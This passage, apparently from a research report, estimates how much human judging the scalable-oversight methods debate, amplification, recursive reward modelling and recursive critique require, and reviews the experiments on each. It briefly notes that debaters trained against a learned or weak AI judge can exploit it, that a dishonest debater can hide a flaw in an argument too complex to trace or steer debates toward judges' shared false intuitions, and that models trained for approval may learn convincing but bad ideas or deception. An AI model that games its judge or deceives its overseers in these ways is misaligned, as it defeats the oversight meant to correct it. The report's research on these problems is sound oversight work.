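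Despite these objections, people probably cost more than computing in the stages of training that depend on their judgements. Llama 2's final reinforcement learning run took at most 37 hours. Even with 10,000 processors at $2.50 an hour, it would have cost less than $1 million, well below the $5–8 million that Lambert's figures suggest for the comparisons. Including the computing for reward models and failed runs would narrow the gap. Human data is also clearly no longer a minor expense, since Mercor's revenue from model developers in half a year was many times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for the computing in GPT-4's final run.

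### Where the training budget goes

Cottier and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, broke down the development costs of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and counted the share used to develop each model, including for experiments.

| Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
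| Research and development staff, including company shares | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Cottier and colleagues say that they left the cost of acquiring training data out of these shares. The staff are researchers, engineers and managers, so the table doesn't include contractors who compare answers. The breakdown therefore can't confirm or refute Zhu and Kang's claim.

The hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost about $90 million. If that was between 47% and 64% of the total, GPT-4 cost roughly $140–190 million to develop, and $8 million of preference data would have added 4–6%. Adding the $1 billion a year that large laboratories now reportedly spend on data would have multiplied the total several times over, but that sum covers many models and experiments, and computing costs have also grown. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs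 had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reaches much larger numbers because it estimates a different cost, that of paying people to write from scratch all the text that 64 language models were trained on. Even at low wages, this came to 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Kandpal and Raffel are concerned with what developers owe the people who wrote the books, articles and code, most of whom received nothing. They don't estimate what developers spend on human judgements, and most of the text they price existed before anyone trained a model on it.

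### Why more money saves little time

The 11,600 hours of judging in the earlier example of 100,000 long comparisons would cost about $580,000 at $50 an hour, whether 100 or 200 people did the work. A laboratory with ten times that budget would still have to wait at least 6.5 weeks for the setup and turnarounds.

Extra money is more useful between projects, when it can be spent on retaining trained judges. Keeping 100 people on call for 25 hours a week at $50 an hour costs $125,000 a week, even if there is nothing for them to judge. A company that expects to train several models a year may find this expense worthwhile.

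Paying specialists more mostly gets more hours from the same few people. In the earlier example, 20 professionals with five spare hours a week needed more than a year to do 5,450 hours of judging. If doubling their pay from $150 to $300 an hour persuaded all of them to work ten hours a week, the cost would rise from about $820,000 to $1.6 million and the work would still take about six months. Recruiting more professionals at the original rate would be faster and wouldn't raise the cost of judging, but only if enough people qualify and want the work.

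CloudFactory describes a medical AI company that had this problem. It hired several physicians at about $150 an hour to label images outside working hours, and they finished only 10,000 in six months. At that pace, the 100,000 images that a complex system often needs would take five years. CloudFactory tells the story to sell the services of its own annotators, who aren't physicians, and it doesn't say how many physicians the company hired or how many hours they worked. But the company was already paying physicians' rates and still didn't have enough of their time.

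## How much human judging does debate require?

A person needs about ten minutes to judge a debate between two AI systems, roughly ten times as long as annotators take to compare two short chat replies. Training by debate could require a million judgements. Few developers could pay for them or wait for them, so a practical version has to reduce either the number of debates people judge or how much they check in each.

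### Experiments with human judges

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that AI safety needs social scientists. Whether debate works depends partly on how people reason and whether their biases let a skilled liar win, which mathematics can't settle. They suggested studying this with human debaters before AI systems could debate well. Researchers could measure how well ordinary people judge, whether tests can identify the best judges, and whether training helps the others.

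The early results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories, and hired freelance writers to rebut them. Of the 144 people who applied to judge, the researchers tried out 32 and kept the best 16. In the trial, these 16 took a median of 73 seconds to decide after reading the opening arguments, another 56 seconds after the rebuttals, and 117 seconds more once they could see the story.

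In the main experiment, judges could consult the story for up to five minutes per judgement. They chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the quoted extracts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The arguments also didn't help when the researchers changed the bonuses to make judges abstain unless they were fairly sure.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used similar questions but didn't let the judge see the story at all. Two debaters had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them after each round and decided when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

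Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. They took from February to August 2023 to complete 413 sessions, and the project lasted nearly a year from the first trials to the final results.

Michael and colleagues put a price on the judge's time. A judge's score was

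$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge who was 90% sure, another round was worth the cost if it raised that confidence by just two percentage points. Even so, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong had ended after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The researchers suspect that judges also counted the effort of reading another round, which the formula left out.

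In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, which let them collect far more judgements. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. The judges practised for five weeks and then had four weeks to judge 47 questions each. The project collected 6,476 judgements and used more than a thousand hours of the judges' time, or over nine minutes per judgement. A transcript had at most 900 words, so it took less than four minutes to read once.

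Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could ask questions during the debate were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript. If that holds elsewhere, developers can save the time judges spend writing questions and waiting for replies.

The people in these experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates, who then judged 121 factual claims with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The participants completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes. Participants judged 8.8 debates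 on average, which implies that about 51 people judged debates. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited about 690 people to judge one claim each about a little-known topic in science or technology, such as whether scientists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules. They kept the responses of 507. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words a turn. Of the 92 people who judged a debate on their own and then answered the question it had covered, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among 80 other people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

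| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge read | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Arguments, one round of rebuttals, the story | 72% | 75% without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 1,000 words | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | Up to 900 words | 88% | 78% with consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI systems | Three rounds | 70% | 60% with consultancy |
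| Carro and colleagues | AI systems | Up to 600 words | 58% | 49% with consultancy |

In the last four experiments, debate beat consultancy by nine or ten percentage points. This probably overstates debate's advantage over ordinary RLHF, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a real assistant usually tries to be right. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. They found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts (78% and 80%), perhaps because GPT-4 was a poor liar and debater.

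The result from Carro and colleagues also needs some caution. Their debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement could be a drift back towards that level. The groups were also small enough that chance could explain the nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Still, their findings agree with the earlier ones, and the people who started with a false general belief about the topic improved most, from 20% to 44%.

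### A million debates

OpenAI's summarisation model trained on a million episodes, which is a reasonable guess for debate as well. At 11 minutes per debate, people would need

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 11}{60} \approx 183{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

to judge them all. That is about 92 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred judges working 25 hours a week would take 73 weeks. At the £16.93 an hour that Carro and colleagues paid people to judge single debates, the pay alone would be about £3.1 million.

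A large AI developer could afford that, but the delay would be worse than you would expect from the total, because people have to judge the earlier debates before the later ones can take place. Hubinger's worry that human judging would make debate uncompetitive as a training method looks justified if a person has to decide every debate.

Judges could work faster. In the pilot by Parrish and colleagues, they spent about two minutes on the opening arguments and rebuttals together. At that speed, judging a million debates would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 person-years, but the pilot's arguments didn't make judges more accurate.

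Michael and colleagues propose training the debaters against a learned judge, a model that predicts people's verdicts. People would keep judging some new debates as the debaters improve or move on to new subjects, and the model would learn from those too.

Suppose people judge 5,000 debates before training starts and another 1,000 in each of ten later rounds. These numbers are illustrative, but the first is close to the 6,476 judgements that Khan and colleagues collected.

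| Who judges a million debates | Human judgements | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per debate | 1,000,000 | 183,000 | 92 |
| Learned judge, labels collected once | 5,000 | 920 | 0.5 |
| Learned judge, ten further rounds of labels | 15,000 | 2,750 | 1.4 |

With ten further rounds, the judging would take a hundred people just over a week in total. Setup and the ten turnarounds would take up most of the calendar time.

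The debaters could learn to exploit the learned judge, as the Pong player exploited its reward model. There is some evidence that debate makes this less likely. Khan and colleagues had a model pick the most persuasive of several drafts, sometimes 16 or more, for each argument. Judges became more accurate when debaters used this method, including AI judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection. Judges became less accurate when consultants, who argue without an opponent, used it. A debater's best false argument still has to survive a reply from an equally capable opponent.

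Choosing among drafts puts much less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does. In later experiments, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it.

Michael and colleagues also warn that a learned judge built on a capable language model may base its verdict on what the model learned in training instead of on the debate. It would then predict people's verdicts well on familiar subjects but be useless on the subjects debate is meant for, where the model hasn't learned the answer. Training the judge on human verdicts instead of correct answers might help, but they aren't sure it would be enough.

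The supply of suitable questions also limits how fast people can produce labels. A judge's verdict doesn't show whether the debate worked if the judge already knew the answer. In the experiments with stories, each person could judge only one question per story, because the first debate gave away parts of the plot. Judges also learn about a subject as they judge, so a developer has to keep finding new questions, new judges or both.

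### AI systems as judges

Several of the same experiments also used language models as judges, which gives an idea of how well a learned judge might do. In the work by Khan and colleagues, the best AI judge was right 76% of the time with debate, compared with 88% for people. The AI judge started from a much lower baseline than people did, getting 48% of the questions right without help. Neither the human nor the AI judges could see the stories.

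Rahman and colleagues found that, after a debate about a COVID-19 claim, an ordinary AI judge was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when they gave the AI judges personas with the demographic details and beliefs of particular kinds of people.

Carro and colleagues tested eight newer or smaller models and found no consistent pattern. Without any persona, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though Claude's drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of three other commercial models changed too little to rule out chance. All three small open models became less accurate. The worst, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

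The commercial models were right so often before the debate that it could add little. Their training data probably included the facts, whereas the story questions were new to them. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

They tested this more directly by instructing models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%, while people with false beliefs more than doubled their accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, because the instructions told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and the models may have followed only the first part. But the result gives developers a reason not to assume that an AI judge will change its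 mind when a person would.

### How little the judge has to check

So far, each judge has read a whole debate. In theory, debate should take much less of the judge's effort, because the debaters do nearly all the work and the judge settles one small point.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei made the argument in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a problem takes to solve. A judge with limited time can check a proposed solution to any problem in a class called NP, much as a person can quickly check a finished sudoku. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

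Debate requires little human judging because each debate follows one path through a much larger argument. Suppose that each claim rests on ten smaller claims and that the argument goes ten levels deep, so that it has ten billion claims at the bottom. A debater who knows that one of these is false can start at the top, challenge the claim at each level that depends on it, and reach it in ten steps. The judge rules only on that claim.

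Irving and colleagues tested debate with images. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels.

Their proof had a serious gap because it allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, and an honest debater might need an impossible amount of it to defend a true answer. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed how to avoid this problem with doubly-efficient debate. "Doubly" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest debater has vastly more computing power.

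Imagine a procedure that would answer the question correctly in $T$ steps, some of which call for a human judgement. Nobody wants to pay people to carry it out. The debate then goes roughly as follows:

1. One debater states the result of the procedure and the state it had reached halfway.
2. The opponent, who has also worked through the procedure, says which half contains a mistake.
3. The first debater gives the halfway state of that half, and the opponent chooses again.
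4. When only one step is left in dispute, the judge checks it.

Each round halves the disputed part, so 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. For a procedure of $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$, only slightly more than the work of carrying out the procedure. The judge's work grows with $S \log T$, where $S$ is the amount of memory the procedure uses. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the procedure is.

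Human judgements vary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this by treating each one as a random draw with some fixed probability of "yes". If a change of size $\varepsilon$ in those probabilities can change the final result by at most $K\varepsilon$, the judge needs to make on the order of $K^2$ judgements. Procedures in which small shifts of opinion can add up to a different answer therefore need many more judgements than those whose answer barely depends on any one judgement. At $K = 100$, the bound is around ten thousand judgements for a single debate.

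In 2026 Brown-Cohen, Irving and four others asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, if both debaters play perfectly. For a question whose description is $n$ bits long, they proved that debate with a judge of limited power can decide exactly the same problems when the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. If the answer depends on every bit of the description, the judge must read at least that order of bits under any protocol. They also showed that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, then $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

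These results measure how much the judge looks at, not how long it takes to understand. A person asked whether step 734,112 of a calculation is correct may first need to learn what the calculation is about. If each check took one minute, a million debates would need about 17,000 hours of judging, or roughly eight person-years. If the judge also needed five minutes of background for each debate, the total would be 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 person-years.

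The proofs also assume that the judge is right about the last small claim, or wrong only in the random way described above. And they assume that a debater who knows an argument is false can find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that this second assumption can fail. In debates about physics problems, a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many parts that neither side could say where it went wrong, though both knew it did. Michael and colleagues didn't see this in their debates about stories, where the evidence was a few quotations. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since proposed a protocol designed to prevent this problem.

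In the original proposal, the judge needs to rule on only one part of the debate. None of the five experiments with human judges tested this, and Khan and colleagues point out that their judges read full transcripts instead. The ten-minute figure therefore comes from a simpler kind of debate than the one in the theory, and nobody yet knows how much time judging a single step would save.

### Panels of judges

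Other researchers think one judge per debate is too few. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Random errors do limited damage because the same lie won't fool judges consistently. But if most people share a false intuition, debaters can learn to steer every debate towards it, which Voudouris and colleagues call judge hacking. This is easier when the protocol lets one small claim decide the whole debate. One remedy the researchers suggest is a jury of people who are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

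Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but voted separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for any of their methods with human judges.

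Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the panel. Carro and colleagues drew the groups from experiments with 324 people, who were individually right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority vote should be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Weighting by confidence then corrected the verdict in two more of the 72 groups.

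Panels help much more when the individual judges are already good. The table applies the same formula to three of the experiments.

| Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of three | Judges needed for about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (Carro and colleagues) | 63% | About 49 |
| 70% (Rahman and colleagues) | 78% | 9 |
| 88% (Khan and colleagues) | 96% | 3 |

Having three people judge each of a million debates would take 550,000 hours, or 275 person-years. Training a learned judge on 15,000 human-labelled debates would take 2,750 hours of judging with one person per debate, or 8,250 with three. A developer could manage that, but 49 judges per debate would take 135,000 hours, approaching the 183,000 needed for one person to judge each of the million debates.

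Discarding uncertain verdicts may be a more efficient way to get accurate ones. In a pool of debate judgements from Carro and colleagues, 61.3% were right overall, but among the 27.6% with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. Each usable verdict therefore took about 3.6 judgements, slightly more than a panel of three, but was considerably more accurate than the panel's. Khan and colleagues needed fewer judgements because their judges were better to begin with. By keeping the 65% of verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, they reached 94% accuracy with about 1.5 judgements per usable verdict. However, judges are confident mostly about easy debates, so the system would get little feedback on the hard ones. Discarding uncertain verdicts also wouldn't correct false intuitions that people hold confidently.

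Discussion among judges seems to be a poor use of time. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of two to four people read the same debate and then discussed it in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator to keep the conversation going. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence went up. Chatting with two AI systems that argued opposite sides raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

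Adding AI judges takes no human time, but it didn't reliably help. Going from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference with any method of combining their verdicts. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models with different personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, members in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than members in an incorrect minority adopted it. This fits the prediction by Voudouris and colleagues that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

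The need for balance also makes human panels slower to set up. Rahman and colleagues had to screen nearly ten people for each judge they accepted to get a balanced group for one subject. That group might not be balanced on another subject, because people who disagree about vaccines may share the same mistaken intuitions about physics. A developer training a system on many subjects might therefore have to repeat the screening for each one.

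## What does amplification ask of people?

People do more in amplification than in debate, where they only give a verdict. They also write what the system learns from: the subquestions that break up a problem, and an answer that draws on the replies. Writing usually takes longer than choosing, so amplification would take a great deal of human time if people did all of the writing for every training question.

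### One round, step by step

In their 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues use the example of a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A round on that question goes like this:

1. A person reads the question. The designs may run to hundreds of pages, but the person can look up small parts of them as needed.
2. The person writes a subquestion, such as which design would be more useful to passengers.
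3. A copy of the current model answers it.
4. The person reads the answer and writes another subquestion, perhaps about cost, and later one about risks. This continues for a fixed number of subquestions.
5. The person combines the answers into a verdict on the two designs.
6. A second model, the imitator, studies the record and learns to write the subquestions and final answers that the person would have written.
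7. The imitator takes the person's place on many more questions, while copies of the current model answer its subquestions.
8. The current model trains to give the resulting answers directly.

People act in steps 1, 2, 4 and 5. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated model to help even with choosing the subquestions and weighing the answers. Weighing the answers is probably the hardest part to hand over to a model, because it involves value judgements, such as which risks a city should accept to save money.

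Before the first round, the designers also have to choose training questions that include the ones they care about and every kind of subquestion that might come up, or the model will be a poor assistant.

### How the steps multiply

Suppose that a person splits a question into three subquestions, splits each of those into three, and does the same once more. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 questions to split and 27 at the bottom to answer directly. Each split requires three subquestions and a combined answer, so people would write 13 × 4 + 27 = 79 things to answer one question. In general, with $b$ subquestions per split and $d$ levels of splitting, the number is

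$$W = (b+1)\,\frac{b^d - 1}{b - 1} + b^d.$$

If a split takes ten minutes in all and a direct answer takes five, the tree needs nearly four and a half hours of work. With six levels instead of three, it needs about 120 hours.

In amplification, a person splits only the top question in the tree, and the current model answers the three subquestions using what it learned in earlier rounds. Once the model can answer questions that need one level of splitting, it can help a person with questions that need two. Depth comes from repeating the rounds, and each round adds calendar time.

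The table shows the effect for a million training questions, with the same guesses about time.

| Who splits and combines | Questions people work on | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| People, at all three levels | 1,000,000 | 4.4 million |
| People, at the top level only | 1,000,000 | 167,000 |
| An imitator that learns from 10,000 human examples | 10,000 | 1,700 |

The 10,000 examples in the last row can't all come at the start, because the imitator needs updating throughout training.

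Hubinger describes a simpler arrangement without a separate imitator. The model itself stands in for the person, either a fixed fraction of the time or more often when it is more confident. He considers this effectively the same procedure. If the model stood in on 99% of a million questions, people would handle 10,000 of them, the same number as in the last row. But this only works if the model does what the person would have done. A model that is confident and wrong would take over questions on which a person could have corrected it.

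### Experiments without people

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five tasks, with a short program in place of the person each time. In one task, the model had to find where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated, say, 20 times. The program asked the model where the item would be after 10 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 10, and gave the second reply as the answer. The other tasks were just as mechanical, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

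The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task. By comparison, a model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost as quickly, although it used about twice as much computing per question. Learning to split a problem took far fewer examples than learning to solve it because splitting is much simpler.

If a person had done the program's work at ten minutes per call, the experiments would have needed 1,000 to 4,000 hours of work per task. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, partly because the imitator might have to be a good language model. Good language models now exist, so an imitator would start with a large advantage. But these experiments don't show whether people can split hard questions usefully.

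Christiano and colleagues think people probably can. They point out that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy, their answers are worth learning from. Organisations of people often outperform individuals, and copies of a model have no conflicting interests to manage.

### When people did the splitting

Ought, a research organisation, studied this question under the name "factored cognition", asking when a group of people can do complex thinking if each person sees only a small part of the problem. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described two web applications for these experiments. In Mosaic, people answered questions by writing subquestions for others to answer. In Relay, people could divide up the work however they liked.

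Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said that the early experiments were small and that the participants already knew what amplification was and why researchers were interested in it. Ought planned to move on to contractors. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week, about two and a half hours each. The judges could read no more than 650 characters, about 110 words, which takes about half a minute.

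By then Ought had stopped asking people to split up tasks and was asking them to split up the evaluation of an expert's work. In one experiment, participants checked short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People caught some of the bad arguments by noticing an implausible step in the case for a false claim. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for short arguments.

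Even a little disagreement over individual steps leads people to reject many sound arguments. If people wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, they will accept a sound five-step argument only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Having several people check each step would help, but it would also multiply the work.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which people took ten-minute turns on mathematics and programming problems, each continuing from the last person's notes. One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers had an obvious intermediate step, a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Other problems seemed harder to divide, and some people spent their turns tidying the notes and planning what to do next. If each person needed four of their ten minutes to catch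 up, an hour's progress would take ten people and 100 minutes. The organisers regarded the experiment as a small piece of evidence about a larger question.

Researchers disagree about how much such experiments can show. Ought considered very hard tests, such as having people who hadn't read a textbook solve its hardest exercise together in short turns. Success would have been strong evidence for amplification, but failure would have been weaker evidence against it, because the tree might be too large for any group of people to work through even if a model trained on one level at a time could handle it.

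### Summarising books

OpenAI used a form of amplification to train versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, but to train the model they read only short pieces of text.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, or 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. In each task, labellers worked on one step of this process, and either wrote a summary of that step's text or compared two of the model's summaries of it. They judged summaries only against that text, even when it consisted of the model's earlier summaries.

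Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes. Writing a summary took another 4 minutes, and comparing two summaries took another 1.5. Labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, which spread the reading time over three comparisons and brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

Wu and colleagues estimate that summarising a whole book takes a labeller more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. In the time labellers need for 100,000 of the smaller tasks, they could summarise at most 2,000 books.

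Splitting the work saves this time only because people judge a sample of the parts and the model applies what it has learned to the rest. If a person read all 200 passages and made one comparison for each, it would take over 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and writing the summary. One model trained only on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them, yet it summarised whole books about as well as a model trained on every part of the tree.

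Adding more human judgements at the higher levels didn't help, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the drop or rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed less when they worked from incoherent summaries. A model should therefore be reasonably good at the lower levels before people spend time judging the higher ones.

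The model's finished summaries were uneven and often read like lists of events. Labellers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7 and over 15% a score of 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Summarising a book in parts can also miss an early detail in a mystery that matters only at the end, or a romance that develops through hints too small for any chapter summary. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text, which would have caught some of these errors but made their task harder.

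People still had to read whole books to find out how good the summaries were. Two labellers read each of the 40 books in the final test. At 12 hours a book, that is about 960 hours of reading.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a related method called recursive reward modelling. People first train an assistant on a simple task with ordinary feedback and a reward model. The assistant then helps them judge a more capable system on a harder task, and that system can help them judge the next one.

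One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to judge it takes a long time, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. The person reads these reports and gives feedback on the novel.

As a rough estimate, reading two 100,000-word novels takes about 14 hours at 240 words a minute, so 5,000 comparisons would take about 70,000 hours. If four assistants each wrote a 500-word report on every novel, a person could read the eight reports for a pair in about 17 minutes, and the comparisons would take about 1,400 hours. Training the four assistants with 5,000 ten-minute judgements each would add about 3,300 hours. The total would be about 4,700 hours, less than a tenth of the original, and developers could reuse the assistants.

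Ten minutes is probably not enough, because a person would normally have to read the novel to judge whether a plot summary is accurate. Training the summariser therefore needs something like the book tree, with all its errors.

Leike and colleagues describe the person's feedback as "increasingly leveraged", because the assistants do a growing share of the evaluation. They list the amount of feedback the method needs as an open question. A capable system may already understand ideas such as fairness and cooperation, so people could explain what they want with little feedback. But a system that doesn't generalise as people do might need a lot more. Deliberately searching for weaknesses in the reward model could also produce so many new cases that it becomes impractical for people to review them all.

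Leaving something out of the evaluation could cause problems however much feedback people give. If no assistant reports on the novel's originality, for example, training won't reward the system for originality. Leike and colleagues suggest that one assistant could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could look for gaps. They also don't know whether mistakes by the early assistants would grow as later systems learned from them, or whether training could correct those mistakes.

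### Feedback or demonstrations

In the basic form of amplification, people write demonstration answers that the model learns to copy. In recursive reward modelling, they only give feedback on the system's output. Hubinger considers this a major advantage for training competitiveness, since people may find feedback easier to give than demonstrations and may give it more reliably. He also describes a version of amplification that needs no demonstrations, in which the model is trained to win the approval of a person assisted by a copy of the model.

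The difference affects who can do the work as well as how long it takes. Leike and colleagues note that non-experts can often give feedback, while only experts can demonstrate an expert task. They weren't sure which approach would need more examples.

Wu and colleagues compared the two on the opening passages of books, using a model with 6 billion parameters. The hours in the table are calculated from their average times of 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 minutes for a comparison.

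| Training data | Hours of human work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 | Worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 | Clearly better than the row above |

Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons cut the time required by about a third and, with the larger amount of data, also produced a better model. Both mixed models still began with thousands of demonstrations, so the experiment supports using feedback after demonstrations, not in place of them.

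Feedback also has a weakness that demonstrations lack. Hubinger warns that a model trained for approval could learn to offer ideas that sound convincing but are bad, and people might take a long time to notice. In several of his proposals, a person also uses a model to help check each new version for signs of deception. Making that check part of training, instead of doing it at intervals, could prevent deception from developing, but he thinks it could require much more oversight. People could use the hours saved by not writing demonstrations for these checks.

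### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people can judge work they couldn't do themselves by judging criticisms of it. The team is different from the one that studied hurried judges. In the study, 32 graduates, most of them full-time annotators, answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Other participants read two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and chose an answer. Others then read the same answers along with two of these critiques and chose an answer. Each step had a nominal limit of 20 minutes.

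| Subject | Accuracy: answer → critique → critique of critiques | Minutes for each step |
|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% → 58% → 61% | 18.4 → 17.0 → 15.8 |
| Mathematics | 66% → 83% → 91% | 14.6 → 14.6 → 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 72% → 79% → 84% | 17.8 → 13.9 → 10.3 |
| Visual puzzles | 65% → 75% → 80% | 16.7 → 16.0 → 15.0 |
| Civil service exam | 70% → 84% → 86% | 16.3 → 15.5 → 12.6 |

The last step, critiquing the critiques, is usually quicker and always more accurate, but it depends on two answers and two critiques by other people. In mathematics the five contributions took about 74 minutes in total. Wen and colleagues compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among several critiques that took the same total effort. The critiques of critiques were at most four percentage points more accurate, which is fewer than three questions out of 64. Most of the improvement therefore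 seems to come from spending more work on each question.

That matters less if AI systems write the answers and critiques, because people then do only the final step. Wen and colleagues tried this with two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on questions too hard for most of the annotators, who got 44% of the mathematics and 34% of the English right on their own. When the larger model wrote the mathematics answers and critiques, people were right 69% of the time after reading two answers and 70% after also reading two critiques. They were nearly nine points more accurate than the model's own critiques. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, judges helped by an AI system did no better than the system alone.

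Another layer of critiques didn't improve accuracy. With the larger model, accuracy in mathematics fell from 70% to 66%. With the smaller model, it fell from 56% to 55% in mathematics and from 67% to 64% in English. These differences are one to three questions each, so they could be chance, but they don't support the hope that judging gets easier with every layer.

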